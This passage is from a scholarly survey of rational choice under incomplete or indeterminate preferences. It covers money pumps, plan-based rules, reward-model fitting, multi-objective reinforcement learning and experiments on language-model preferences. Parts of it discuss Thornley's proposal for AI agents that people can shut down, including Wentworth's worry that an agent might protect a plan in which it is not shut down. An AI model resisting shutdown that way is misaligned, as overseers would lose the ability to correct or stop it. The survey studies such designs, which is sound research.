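These steps reproduce the chances that a hyperplanner would have used. Suppose a person faces two offers, and accepting both would be a sure loss. On 30% of the precisifications it is best to accept only the first offer, on 20% only the second, and on 50% neither. She accepts the first offer with probability 0.3, and if she accepts it, she is certain to refuse the second. If she refuses the first, 70% of the precisifications remain, and she accepts the second with probability 2/7. Her overall chance of accepting only the second offer is therefore 0.2, which matches the 20% of precisifications on which that is best.

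Williams finds some support for the scoreboard in how people classify colours. Suppose there are 99 borderline patches running from nearly red to nearly orange, and 100 equally important places to draw the line. If someone sees patch 91 by itself, it counts as red on only 9 of the 100 lines. But once she has called the first 90 patches red in order, only 10 lines remain, and patch 91 is red on 9 of them. The model therefore explains why a person who has called one patch red feels pressure to say the same of the next. Williams acknowledges that it doesn't explain why people who finally switch to "not red" then tend to take back their last few answers.

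How much one choice restricts later ones depends on which precisifications are on the list. If the two original functions are the only ones, the guardian who gives up life A+ (11, 1) for B (0, 10) crosses off happiness. She must then refuse to exchange B for A, which avoids the loss, but she must also refuse to exchange it for a life that scores 1,000 and 9.9. If every weighted average of the two functions is admissible, her choice eliminates only those that give happiness a weight above 0.45. She must still refuse A, but she may accept the life that scores 1,000 and 9.9. Williams ties the list to a period of action but does not say when that period ends, so it is also unclear whether a donor who chose the arts charity last year starts again with a full list.

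### Waiting, and making up one's mind

Williams reports a puzzle that Elga raised about an earlier version of this theory. Suppose the broker will pay Alpha a few dollars, worth one point, to put off his decision for five minutes. Waiting seems obviously right, since he will have the same options afterwards. But Alpha knows that he will then choose at random, so waiting is worth 56 if he is Omega and −94 if he isn't, the same as the coin toss that the broker would pay him to accept. The scoreboard forbids waiting for the same reason it forbids the toss, which is that on each precisification either investing now or refusing now is better. Yet waiting and then investing would be worth 101 if he is Omega, and waiting and then refusing would be worth −89 if he isn't. If whole courses of action are judged instead, only those that begin with waiting are permissible.

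Alpha could decide now what he will do after the wait. That solves this case, but the reward for waiting might instead be a chance of a better offer if, say, the United Nations votes a certain way, and nobody plans for every such possibility. A more general solution is to permit a step if it belongs to the best complete plan on some precisification still on the list, so that Alpha never has to choose a whole plan. Williams thinks this position is stable but has a drawback. People usually explain a choice by what they want and what they expect to follow from each available option, but the rule explains it by its agreement with a plan they never made.

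He is more attracted to a solution he calls *mind-making*. If there is no fact about whether Alpha is Omega, there may also be no fact about whether he should believe it, or about which choice is rational. If Alpha assumes that he will act rationally, waiting is best on both precisifications. On the one where he is Omega, it will be rational to invest after the wait, so he should be certain that he will, and waiting is worth 101. On the one where he is not, he should be certain that he will refuse, and waiting is worth −89.

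On this reading, acting changes what Alpha believes. He knows that he has invested and assumes that he acted rationally, so he concludes that he is Omega. He knows this judgment is arbitrary, but he really holds it, and crossing off a precisification records it. On a more modest reading, the list is only a way of keeping track. Alpha is as undecided as before about whether he is Omega and only acts as if he had settled the question.

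Mind-making requires Alpha to be certain, on each precisification, about a choice that he knows has an even chance of going either way. This breaks the rule that beliefs should match known chances, but Williams accepts it because he thinks the assumption of rationality gives Alpha further information about what he will do. Under mind-making, Alpha also prefers waiting and then choosing at random to tossing a coin for the same payment, though both offer the same outcomes with the same chances. Williams finds this "both intriguing and puzzling" but knows of no argument against it. He adds that the two can lead to different results later, because investing by his own random choice crosses off a precisification and so protects Alpha from the buyback, whereas investing because of a coin toss leaves both precisifications on the list. This difference justifies the preference only for someone who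 already accepts the scoreboard.

### Elga's case against narrowing, planning and sequences

Elga had already considered three rules of this kind for his example of a person who is offered two bets on rain, one after the other. Each rule is meant to stop her from refusing both bets, without telling her what to do with either bet alone.

Under the *narrowing* rule, her probabilities change to fit what she does. If she refuses the bet against rain, she drops every probability of rain below 60%, and the bet on rain is favourable at all the probabilities that remain. Elga objects that acting is not evidence about the weather. Suppose she may reasonably go out in either an uncomfortable rain poncho or a suede jacket that water would ruin. Narrowing implies that she should become confident that it will rain if she puts on the poncho, and confident that it won't if she puts on the jacket, though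 she has learned only what she is wearing.

Under the *planning* rule her probabilities stay the same, but by refusing the bet against rain she forms a plan to accept the bet on rain, and she keeps to it. Elga's counterexample is Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation Sally refuses the bet against rain and is then offered the bet on rain. In another she is offered only the bet on rain. When she considers it, her beliefs about rain and the consequences of accepting or refusing are the same in both situations. Yet the planning rule allows her to refuse the bet on rain only if she was not offered the earlier bet. Defenders of *resolute choice* reply that people who keep to their plans do better in the long run. Elga answers that if Sally doesn't mind breaking a plan, a rule against doing so is no better justified than a rule against breaking mirrors.

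The *sequence* rule permits Sally to refuse each bet but not both. This does not avoid the problem, because a perfectly rational person must also avoid irrational sequences. Although Sally's second refusal is permissible in itself, she still has to take the bet on rain in one situation but not in the other.

Elga's objection to narrowing is weaker when the set represents indeterminacy about value. Someone who becomes confident of rain because she put on a poncho may be wrong, since it will either rain or not. If there is no fact about whether happiness or accomplishment matters more, an arbitrary judgment between them cannot be wrong in that way. Mind-making also avoids the problem in Sally's case. A guardian who has given up A+ for B has come to judge that accomplishment matters more, so her attitude differs from that of a guardian who has held B from the start, and the two may have different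 obligations. The modest reading of the scoreboard avoids the poncho objection, because Alpha's beliefs stay the same, but it leaves him in Sally's position. Mind-making faces a different difficulty, because many people who settle a hard choice don't seem to form such a judgment. A donor can send her box of goods to the arts charity without believing that art matters more than she thought that morning. Chang's objection to settling hard choices by fiat also applies to mind-making.

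### Moss on changing one's mind

Sarah Moss agrees with Elga that the past should not bind a person in this way, but she doesn't conclude that rational people have precise probabilities. She holds that what is rational for a person at a given time depends only on the person's attitudes at that time. In *Credal Dilemmas*, she argues that the same permissive rules should govern people with imprecise probabilities and people in moral dilemmas. On Moss's account, a person with a set of probability functions *identifies* with one of them when she has to act, and she may do what is best according to that function. She may later identify with a different one.

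Sartre's student shows why this is plausible. Suppose he decides to join the Free French, buys a train ticket, and changes his mind overnight. He has wasted the fare, but few people would call either decision irrational. Similarly, Alpha may invest while identifying with the precisification on which he survives, then change his mind and accept the buyback. He loses five points without ever acting irrationally. If he accepts the buyback without having changed his mind, he acts irrationally, because the buyback isn't best on the function he still identifies with. This also explains why refusing both of Elga's bets seems wrong. Elga stipulates that the person's state of mind stays the same between the offers, and most readers will assume that this rules out a change of mind.

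The theory treats Sally's two situations alike if she identifies with the same function in both. But the dealer can still use the money pump on a guardian who often changes her mind, since each swap may be rational when she makes it. The theory also depends on what it means to identify with a function. One suggestion is that the person accepts a claim about probabilities for the purpose of deciding, without necessarily believing it. A donor could then act on an exchange rate between art and shelter without thinking it correct. This fits hard choices better than saying that the donor has formed a new belief.

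### Dynamic strong maximality

Sami Petersen proposed a rule that takes past choices into account without changing the agent's beliefs. He was responding to Thornley's plan for AI systems that would let people shut them down. The plan relies on gaps in a system's preferences, and critics had argued that such gaps lead agents to choose dominated strategies. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) sets out to prove that agents with such gaps need not do so.

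He starts from *strong maximality*, a rule from Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). (A different Bradley defends maximality.) The rule rejects any option if the person prefers another to it, and then rejects anything she considers exactly as good as a rejected option. The second step matters only if her preferences are not transitive. Suppose she prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z, but has no preference between X and Z. Maximality permits Z, while strong maximality rejects it because she considers it exactly as good as Y. Determinate betterness is transitive, so the two rules agree about the lives in the earlier examples.

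*Dynamic strong maximality* applies this test to plans. A plan is permissible at some point in a series of choices if and only if

- it is strongly maximal among the plans still available, and
- no other plan that is strongly maximal at that point was previously more choiceworthy.

In the souring pump, the guardian holds A+ and can exchange it for B, and then B for A. At the start, keeping A+ and ending with B are both permissible plans, but ending with A is not, because A+ is better. If she takes B, her remaining options are B and A, and neither is better. The second condition then rules out A, because she rejected it at the start. In the sweetening pump, she holds A and will be offered A+ only if she first accepts B. She has to accept B, because A+ is available and better than A, but she may then keep B or exchange it for A+.

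The rule also handles the case in which Gustafsson's precautionary guardian had to accept a soured version of A. The five possible results of that series are A, B, two soured versions of A and one soured version of B. Only A and B are maximal, so she refuses both soured versions of A and then either accepts B or keeps A.

Petersen's main theorem is that what remains of a plan is permissible at a later point if and only if the plan was permissible earlier. A person who follows the rule therefore never ends up with something worse than another result that she could have planned for. He assumes the following about her and her situation:

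- Her preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it.
- The series of choices is finite, and her probabilities are precise.
- She values a plan at a chance event by the probability-weighted average of what it leads to.
- Her preferences among the remaining plans stay the same as she moves through the series.
- The probability of an event doesn't depend on what she plans to do after it.

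He drops the last assumption for a person who reasons backwards from the final choices. Where she has no preference at a later choice, she makes a separate version of the problem for each permissible option, solves each one, and picks the best solution. The theorem therefore covers more than simple swaps with a dealer, though the guardian must still know which offers may come.

The rule never makes her choose something she disprefers, because its second condition only selects among options between which she has no preference. But it violates Gustafsson's premise that whether a choice is rational depends only on what a person can still reach. At the last of his offers, she must keep A rather than take the soured B, though she could take either if she had not passed up B itself.

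### Options that are no longer available

Huntley and Troffaes (2009), in *Characterizing Factuality in Normal Form Sequential Decision Making*, show that any rule that selects among whole plans without a complete ranking will sometimes make a later choice depend on options that are no longer available. In their first example, a diner can take scones, or decline them and then choose between cake and ice cream. Suppose his permissible plans are to take the scones, or to decline them and have ice cream. If he would also permit himself cake when cake and ice cream were the only options, then his choice at the second stage depends on whether scones were ever offered. Huntley and Troffaes call a rule *factual* if, at any later choice that a permissible plan leads to, it permits the same options as it would if the decision had started there.

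They prove that a rule for whole plans can be factual only if it always permits exactly the top options in some complete ranking, with ties allowed. The main condition behind the result is that if some of the options a rule permits from a large menu also belong to a smaller menu drawn from it, the rule must permit exactly those options from the smaller menu. To see why a factual rule must satisfy this, suppose a person can either take an option outside the smaller menu or go on and choose from the smaller menu. If she goes on, the rule must permit the same options from the smaller menu that it permitted at the outset.

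This condition produces a complete and transitive ranking. Say that X ranks at least as high as Y if the rule permits X when X and Y are the only options. The ranking is complete because the rule must permit at least one option from each pair. Now suppose X ranks at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, and consider the menu of all three. If the rule permits Z from this menu, the condition implies that it also permits Y, since it permits Y from the pair of Y and Z. If it permits Y, it permits X for the same reason. So the rule permits X from the menu of all three, and therefore from the pair of X and Z, which means X ranks at least as high as Z.

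In the example of the lives, maximality permits A when the only alternative is B, and B when the only alternative is A+. A factual rule that permitted both choices would also have to permit A when the only alternative is A+. No rule that respects determinate betterness can permit this, because A+ is determinately better than A. The same argument applies to E-admissibility and to any other rule that passes the small-improvement test.

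A rule can rank all the options and still not be factual. Maximin ranks them all, but adding the same consequence to two gambles, in a case where neither pays out, can change which one it chooses. A factual rule cannot allow this. Maximising expected value is factual, and Huntley and Troffaes know of no interesting factual rule that doesn't use probability and expected value.

Maximality and E-admissibility do have a weaker property, which is that whatever remains of a permissible plan is permissible when judged by itself at the later choice. A person who plans ahead may therefore lose options she would otherwise have had, but she will never plan to do something her rule would forbid at that point. She can also find the permissible plans by working backwards and discarding bad ones as she goes, which helps because the number of plans grows very quickly with the number of choices.

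The theorem shows that Sally's case doesn't depend on anything peculiar to Elga's rules. Suppose two guardians each hold B and can exchange it for A, but only one of them has given up A+. Each option would have the same result for either guardian's child. But Maximality applied to plans requires the guardian who gave up A+ to keep B, and permits the other to do either. We could treat them alike only by ranking A and B, or by no longer judging plans as wholes, which would allow the sure loss. Before any choice is made, there is good reason to adopt a policy of taking past options into account, because it prevents that loss. It is less clear why the guardian should follow the policy once A+ is gone, since her child would be no worse off with A than the other guardian's child would be.

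To follow a rule that depends on options no longer available, a person must know what those options were. If the guardian forgets that she gave up A+, or hands the decision to a successor without saying so, whoever chooses next cannot tell from the remaining options that A is ruled out.

### The argument that agents will fill their gaps

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) imagine an agent that prefers pepperoni pizza (A+) to mushroom (A) but has no preference between anchovy (B) and either. By the small-improvement argument, the agent isn't indifferent between anchovy and the other two, so no utility function represents its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell argue that if such an agent looks ahead, it has an incentive to commit itself to trades between anchovy and the other pizzas in a way that makes its preferences complete.

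To illustrate the argument, suppose the child is equally likely to get life A or life B, and the guardian must adopt a policy before she knows which. If the child gets A, the dealer will offer to replace it with B. If the child gets B, he will offer to replace it with A+.

| Policy | Expected happiness | Expected accomplishment | Ranking the policy fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse either offer | 5 | 5 | none |
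| Refuse B, accept A+ | 10.5 | 0.5 | A+, then A, then B |
| Accept B, refuse A+ | 0 | 10 | B, then A+, then A |
| Accept either offer | 5.5 | 5.5 | A+, then B, then A |

A cautious guardian, who swaps only for something determinately better, refuses either offer. She does worse on both functions than if she had accepted either. Her policy also fits no complete ranking, because A would have to be at least as good as B, and B at least as good as A+, although A+ is better than A. Each of the other policies fits some complete ranking.

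The offers need not be equally likely. If the child has an 80% chance of starting with A, accepting both offers every time would reduce expected happiness. But the guardian can gain 0.2 on each function, compared with refusing both offers, by always accepting A+ and accepting B a quarter of the time. That behaviour is consistent with ranking A+ first and A and B tied below it.

Dynamic strong maximality also forbids the cautious policy but permits the other three. Petersen denies that choosing one of them completes her preferences. He relies on Richard Bradley's distinction between what a person may do, must do and in fact does. If a mule that cannot compare hay with water sets off towards the water, an observer can predict where it will end up, but the mule could equally have set off towards the hay. Similarly, a guardian who chooses B over A+ today may choose A+ tomorrow. She isn't indifferent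 between B and A+ either, since an indifferent person would always choose B+ over A+ and she might not.

In some cases, no complete ranking combined with expected value maximisation fits her choices. Under Petersen's rule, she may choose the modest life C when her options are A, B and C, but she must prefer an even chance of A or B to C. Anyone who maximises expected value and ranks C at least as high as both A and B would also rank C at least as high as that even chance. So the claim that such an agent must act as if its preferences were complete is false in general, although her choices in the dealer's series always fit some complete ranking.

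Whether this answers the objection depends on why one wants the gaps. If the aim is to describe what the guardian values, it matters that several policies were open to her. That may not matter to someone who wants to know how an agent will behave after it has settled on a plan. Wentworth pressed this point about Thornley's proposal, arguing that an agent that had already chosen a plan in which people don't shut it down might protect that plan as firmly as if it had preferred it from the start. Petersen replied that the gaps are needed for what the agent is willing to do when it chooses among plans, and that other parts of Thornley's proposal are meant to prevent it from interfering with the shutdown button.

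Unforeseen offers cause further trouble. Suppose the guardian exchanges A+ for B, believing this to be the last offer, and the dealer then offers A. To avoid the loss she must keep B, though she has never compared all three lives at once and has no preference between A and B. Petersen calls this *trammelling*. He shows that it cannot happen if the new offers lead only to outcomes she already knew to be available. He also proves that if they bring in new outcomes, at least as many choices remain free as there are classes of outcomes, where all outcomes within a class are comparable and none are comparable across classes.

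That limit assumes that comparability is transitive, and determinate betterness usually violates this assumption. A and B are each better than a life that scores −1 on both functions, so each is comparable with it, but they are not comparable with each other. Another of Petersen's results doesn't need the assumption. If some outcomes are unranked against each other and nothing anywhere is better than any of them, an agent always remains free to choose among them. Among the five lives, this covers A+, B+ and C. The result is of little use if every life could be slightly improved.

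Thornley replies to Wentworth and Lorell that an agent who knows an offer may come can take it into account and avoid dominated policies without filling the gaps in its preferences. An agent who doesn't know may do worse than it could have, but an offer it is unaware of cannot motivate it to change its preferences. Suppose the guardian holds A and believes that if she accepts B, there is an even chance that the dealer will then offer A+, which she would take with probability *p*. Accepting B has an expected score of 5.5*p* for happiness and 10 − 4.5*p* for accomplishment, against 10 and 0 for keeping A. Whatever *p* is, neither choice is better on both functions, so she may make either. Thornley thinks the pressure to complete preferences arises only where a far-sighted designer sets the preferences of an agent that considers each trade on its own. Human designers in that position could decide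 to leave the gaps.

Wentworth answers that small decision trees leave out most of the trades a real-world agent might face, so the agent will rarely know which trades it will be offered. He also points out that in Thornley's examples the agent never prefers keeping its gaps to filling them, which is true of the four policies in the table. A guardian who picked one of the three complete rankings by lot and kept to it would never adopt a determinately worse policy. But she would have to follow that ranking in later choices too, even when she still saw no reason to favour the life it put first. An improvement of any size could then settle a choice that had been tied.

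## Representing several welfare functions in an AI system

To follow maximality, an AI system must represent which options are determinately better than others. E-admissibility requires it to represent the admissible value functions themselves, and averaging and minimax regret also require those functions to share a common unit. Designers could write the functions down, perhaps one for each theory of well-being they consider acceptable. More often they train systems on human judgements, and the usual training method produces a single function.

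### How reward models lose the gaps

A reward model is a program that scores an AI system's possible outputs, and developers train the system to produce outputs with high scores. Developers fit the scores to judgements in which a person sees two outputs and picks the better one. The standard assumption, which *PITA* (2025) adopts for aligning language models, is that these picks follow the Bradley–Terry model with one hidden reward function. If outputs *i* and *j* have scores θᵢ and θⱼ, the probability that a person picks *i* is e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ).

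Suppose judges compare three of the lives, with equally many judgements for each pair. They nearly always pick A+ over A, but split evenly between A and B, and between A+ and B. No set of scores can reproduce this, because the even splits require A and A+ to have the same score as B, while the first result requires A+ to score higher than A. The best-fitting scores are about 0.66 for A+, 0 for B and −0.66 for A.

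| Choice | What the judges do | What the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 95% | 79% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 66% |
| B over A | 50% | 66% |

A system that maximises these scores always gives A+ rather than B, and B rather than A. Collecting more judgements of the same kind would not help, because one number per output can only rank two outputs or tie them. The even splits could also come either from judges who are each torn or from two equally large groups of judges who are sure of opposite answers.

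One repair is to fit several sets of scores, as Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) do for language models' choices in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. For each choice, their mixture model draws one set of scores at random, with fixed probabilities, and the choice then follows Bradley–Terry with those scores. The model also allows for some choices that are coin flips. Two sets of scores are enough for the lives. One puts A+ slightly above A and both far above B, and the other puts B far above both, so the mixture reproduces all three of the judges' percentages. In Chawla and colleagues' tests on artificial data, the method reliably recovered up to four sets of scores but did worse with five.

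A mixture model finds the sets that best predict people's choices, so someone still has to decide whether each set is an acceptable reading of "well-being" or a common mistake. Simple pairwise comparisons may also provide too little information to apply E-admissibility. People who are torn between A and the modest life C, and between B and C, could be equally torn when the better compromise D replaces C. Maximality treats C and D alike, but E-admissibility with averages does not. To distinguish C from D, a designer would have to ask a different question, such as whether a person prefers a coin toss between A and B to the compromise.

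### Separating gaps from ties and hedges

An even split could also mean that each judge thinks the options are equally good, or that she likes to hedge. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) reports an experiment designed to separate these explanations. In each of 12 rounds, 218 students at the University of Toronto saw two shapes and could bet on which was larger. One question from one round, selected at random in advance, decided whether a student won 30 Canadian dollars.

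Each round had three questions. In the first two, the student stated, for each of two bets, what chance of winning the prize in a lottery would be as good as the bet. She could give a range instead of a single number, and if the computer then drew a lottery whose chance fell inside her range, she received the bet or the lottery with equal probability. In the third, she chose between the two bets or mixed them with any probabilities she liked.

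A student with a definite degree of belief states one number for each bet, with the two adding up to 100%, and mixes the bets only if both numbers are 50%. A student with complete preferences might still give ranges because she likes to hedge, but hedging can explain only some answers. Suppose she gives the range 45% to 55% for both bets. She is willing to take an even mix of the left bet and a 55% lottery instead of the lottery alone, and likewise for the right bet. If she likes hedging, she must find an even mix of these two mixes at least as good as the lottery. The lottery makes up half of this combination and each bet makes up a quarter, so it wins with a probability of 52.5% whichever shape is larger. She would have to like a 52.5% chance of the prize at least as much as a 55% chance, so hedging cannot explain these ranges.

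Students mixed the bets in 63% of rounds. Of these, 32% fit indifference and 38% fit complete preferences with a taste for hedging. The remaining 30% fit neither, and Halevy and colleagues attribute them to incomplete preferences. They regard this share as a lower bound, because someone with incomplete preferences may happen to answer as if they were complete. The share falls to 26% when counting only the harder rounds and only students who got three easy rounds right. The test also assumes a weak form of transitivity, so some of these answers could instead come from students who violate it.

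One comparison in the experiment resembles comparing lives. Students judged a pair of squares and a pair of rectangles with almost the same areas, and they bet correctly about equally often, 58% of the time for the squares and 55% for the rectangles. They gave at least one range in 32% of rounds with the squares and 54% with the rectangles, and stated exactly 50% for both bets in 50% of rounds with the squares but only 18% with the rectangles. Comparing squares requires comparing one length, while comparing rectangles requires weighing width against height. Combining two dimensions therefore seems to produce gaps where a single dimension produces ties.

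Halevy and colleagues also checked whether minimax regret could explain the ranges. Under that rule, a student's stated range should be a third as wide as the range of her beliefs, which limits its width, but 73% of the ranges broke the rule's conditions. A model by Truman Bewley fits better. In it, a person prefers one bet to another only if the bet is better on every probability function in her set, which is determinate betterness applied to beliefs. Halevy and colleagues add that she mixes when she has no such preference. The ends of her two ranges should then average 50%, and the average was within one percentage point of this in 51% of the rounds with a range.

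These gaps concern beliefs, because one shape really was larger and every student wanted the prize. An experiment on well-being could not pay people for the right answer, though it could give them one of the options they chose. Halevy and colleagues report that Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva did something similar with lotteries whose odds were known. Many people stated wide ranges for what the lotteries were worth, but the design left unclear whether they were hedging or had incomplete preferences.

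### Measuring the welfare of people with vague desires

Economists usually infer a person's welfare from her choices, so they have a similar problem when those choices are inconsistent. One common response, *preference purification*, treats the inconsistencies as mistakes and uses the preferences she would have if she were rational. Thoma (2026) grants in *The precision fallacy* that rational people have complete and transitive preferences, but objects that this requirement does not determine which complete preferences a person should have.

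Thoma's example is a renter who compares flats in pairs and prefers the one with more advantages in size, commute and closeness to nature. She prefers the second flat to the first because it is larger and has a shorter commute. She prefers the third to the second because it is larger and closer to nature. But she prefers the first to the third because it has a shorter commute and is closer to nature, so her preferences form a cycle. To be consistent, she must give up at least one of them, and her desires may not settle which. Thoma concludes that until the renter settles on a ranking, there may be no fact about which flat serves her interests best, a problem that better data would not remove.

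Thoma sees two ways to avoid the fallacy. One is to use a method that allows welfare rankings to be indeterminate, such as Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's. Roughly, their method counts one option as better for a person than another only if she never chooses the other when both are available. This gives a designer the pairwise rankings that maximality needs, but not a set of value functions. The other way is to adopt a more objective notion of welfare, which means deferring less to people's own judgement. A developer who fits one reward function to inconsistent judgements does this too, perhaps without noticing. Thoma observes that the ranking a person eventually settles on may depend on irrelevant features of the situation, such as pictures of nature on an estate agent's wall. An AI system that talks to the renter while she is choosing could easily be another such influence.

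### Finding the permitted options on a list

If the system has a few value functions and a few options, it can find the options that E-admissibility permits by taking the highest scorers on each function, and those that maximality permits by comparing options in pairs. If every weighted average of the functions is admissible, it can't check every weight one by one, but it can use linear programming, which finds the highest or lowest value of a quantity under linear constraints. *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences* (Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho, 2010) gives algorithms of this kind for sets of probability functions. These algorithms assume a single value function, but they carry over if value functions replace the possible states and weights replace the probabilities.

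- **Maximin** requires *n* programs, one to find the lowest expected score of each option.
- **Maximality** requires at most *n*² − *n*, to find the smallest and largest difference between the scores of each pair.
- **E-admissibility** requires *n*, one per option, each testing whether any weights make the option at least as good as all the others.

Life C passes the last test only if some weight *w* on happiness makes 4 at least 10*w* and also at least 10(1 − *w*). The first condition requires a weight of 0.4 or less and the second a weight of 0.6 or more, so C fails. With 100 options, maximality may require solving 9,900 programs, while E-admissibility requires 100, though each is larger because it includes every rival at once. Kikuti and colleagues note that earlier writers, including Troffaes, had given the impression that E-admissibility would be harder to compute.

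A rule called *interval dominance* takes less computation. It rejects an option only if that option's highest expected score is below another option's lowest. It needs about 2*n* programs but can keep options that are determinately worse. In one of Kikuti and colleagues' examples, one option's expected value ranges from 4.3 to 6.45 and another's from 4.2 to 5.1. Because the ranges overlap, neither option rules out the other, although the first is better on every probability function in the set.

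The same loss of information affects decisions made in several stages. With a single value function, a planner can work backwards and replace each later choice with one number, the expected value of the best continuation. With several functions, replacing each later choice with a range can lose information the planner needs. For example, A and B both range from 0 to 10 and A+ ranges from 1 to 11, so the ranges do not show that A+ is better than A but not better than B. Kikuti and colleagues show that maximality and E-admissibility therefore have to keep every surviving strategy in full. Maximin can use ranges if the limits on each probability are independent of the others, but at a later stage it may discard an action that belongs to the best plan judged from the start.

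Uncertain probabilities are harder to compute with than indeterminate values, because probabilities multiply along the branches of a decision tree. In Kikuti and colleagues' experiments, the general method took minutes with only five uncertain events and often failed to reach an answer. A reformulation for simpler cases was fast with up to about ten events. If the probabilities are definite and only the values vary, each strategy has one expected score per value function and the optimization programs stay linear. The main obstacle is then the number of strategies. Kikuti and colleagues describe a small problem with 16 possible situations and two actions in each, which gives 65,536 policies.

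### Policies that earn several returns

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for what it does. The agent's *policy* determines how it acts in each situation, and the policy's *return* is its expected total reward. In *multi-objective* reinforcement learning, the agent receives a separate reward for each objective at each step, so each policy has a list of returns. If the objectives are the two measures of well-being, a policy that leads to life A has returns of (10, 0), one that leads to B has (0, 10) and one that leads to C has (4, 4).

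The policies that no other policy beats form the *Pareto front*. Apart from ties, maximality permits exactly these policies, which here lead to A, B and C. When all averages are admissible, E-admissibility permits the policies that are best for some weighting of the objectives. Here those policies lead to A and B.

If only the original functions are admissible, developers can find an E-admissible policy for each function by training once on each. With two functions and all their averages, they can search the weights as follows:

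1. Train one policy on happiness alone and one on accomplishment alone. These lead to A and B.
2. Find the weight at which the two policies earn the same weighted return. For A and B this is 0.5, where both earn 5.
3. Train a policy at that weight. If it earns no more than 5, no policy is better than both A and B at any weight, and the search ends.
4. If the new policy earns more, add it to the list and repeat the test wherever it ties with its neighbours.

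When C is the only other life available, the search stops after three training runs. If D is available, the run at a weight of 0.5 finds it, because D earns 6. D ties with B at 0.4 and with A at 0.6, and runs at those weights find nothing better. In general, a search that finds *N* policies takes 2*N* − 1 runs if there are no ties. With three or more functions, the ties lie on edges and corners of a many-sided surface, and their number can grow quickly.

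Finding the whole Pareto front is harder. The standard method works backwards from the end and, for each situation, keeps every list of returns that no other list beats. The number of lists can grow rapidly. Suppose an agent makes 20 choices in a row, each between adding to happiness and adding the same amount to accomplishment, and the amount is 1 at the first step, 2 at the second, 4 at the third, and so on. Each of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of choices gives a different pair of returns with the same total, so none beats another, and a system that follows maximality has to keep them all. But for any weighting of the two, either always choosing happiness or always choosing accomplishment is a best policy.

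An agent that can choose a policy at random before it starts can mix the policies that lead to A and B. Maximality then rules out C too, as it did when the coin toss was an option. Mixing also changes what minimax regret requires. Without mixing, the rule requires C, whose greatest regret is 6, but the even mixture has a greatest regret of 5.

To compute minimax regret with *K* reward functions, a system first finds the best possible return on each function by solving *K* ordinary planning problems. A single linear program then finds the randomised policy whose largest shortfall from these returns is smallest. If the reward functions are known only to lie within certain limits, the system needs to check only the corners of the set, since regret is always greatest at one of them. But there may be far too many corners to check, since 20 rewards that each vary independently between a lower and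 an upper limit produce more than a million.

These counts assume that each planning problem is solved exactly. For a large language model, solving each one means doing a training run, which gives an approximate answer. The search through the weights might stop too early if a run fails to find a better policy.

### Whether language models have gaps

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments in which 20 language models had to choose between tasks and then perform them. The models tended to avoid tedious work, and the more capable ones had stronger and more coherent preferences. This fits the prediction that capable agents will have complete preferences, but the experiments could not detect incomplete preferences because the models had to choose one of two tasks.

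Chawla and colleagues also required a choice, but repeated it many times. Seven models with publicly available weights compared 50 items in pairs on each of four tasks. Two tasks, comparing the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes, had correct answers. In the other two, the models chose which of two jokes was funnier and whom a runaway car should hit. The researchers varied the wording, the order and the labels of the options. They then tested whether the choices met a condition that any single ordering with random noise must satisfy. If a model picks X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, it must pick X over Z at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two.

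For nearly every combination of model and task, the choices violated this condition more than a single ordering could explain. The violations remained after controlling for wording and order. For example, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The judges who were torn between A+ and B violate the same condition. They pick A+ over A 95% of the time and A over B half the time, so the condition requires them to pick A+ over B at least 95% of the time.

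The condition can fail for other reasons, though. The mixture model estimated the effective number of orderings behind each model's choices, which equals 1 if one ordering has all the weight. DeepSeek-R1 14B had 4.89 on the car dilemmas, and Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering on those dilemmas but 3.12 on jokes. OLMo 3 7B had 4.86 on city populations, which have a correct ranking, so its several orderings there must reflect confusion about the facts. Several orderings on moral questions therefore need not reflect several sets of values.

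*Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 language models that could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of choosing. When asked what they preferred, the models gave these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. In a second setting that tested revealed preferences, versions of Mistral-3-8B were neutral in nearly every scenario, while LLaMA-3.1 and LLaMA-4 mostly still chose an option. This suggests that forced choices make models look more decided than they are. But neither answer establishes a gap in a model's preferences, because "Equal Preference" means a tie and "Depends" may only mean that the question left out something relevant.

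The small-improvement test could settle this, but no one appears to have published one on a language model. An experimenter would start with two options that a model picks about equally often, improve one slightly, and confirm that the model nearly always picks the improved version over the original. They would then check whether the model still splits about evenly between the improved version and the other option. They would have to shuffle the order of the options, and ideally use improvements of several sizes, since a very small one might go unnoticed.

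Researchers can also give a model an incomplete ranking and check whether it respects the gaps. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and OSS-120B. In one test, the models saw a person's ranking of single items and had to say which of two bundles she would prefer, although the ranking did not settle the answer. All four almost always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when it contained only that item and the other bundle contained 20. They rarely mentioned that they had made an assumption.

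In another test, the ranking itself left some pairs of items uncompared. Claude and Gemini often ranked these pairs anyway or rejected the question as badly specified, while GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B declared items incomparable when the ranking did settle the matter. Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an answer made the models notice gaps more often, but Claude then also chose it when the ranking determined the answer. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, a system that learned a person's incomplete ranking and then reasoned this way would fill the gaps with a rule she never accepted.

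### Agents trained to lack a preference

Thornley's shutdown proposal requires agents to have preferences between courses of events of the same length but not between courses of different lengths. Such an agent should see no reason to prevent people from shutting it down early. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proves that an agent with these preferences that also meets some other conditions will maximise expected utility while ignoring the probability of each length.

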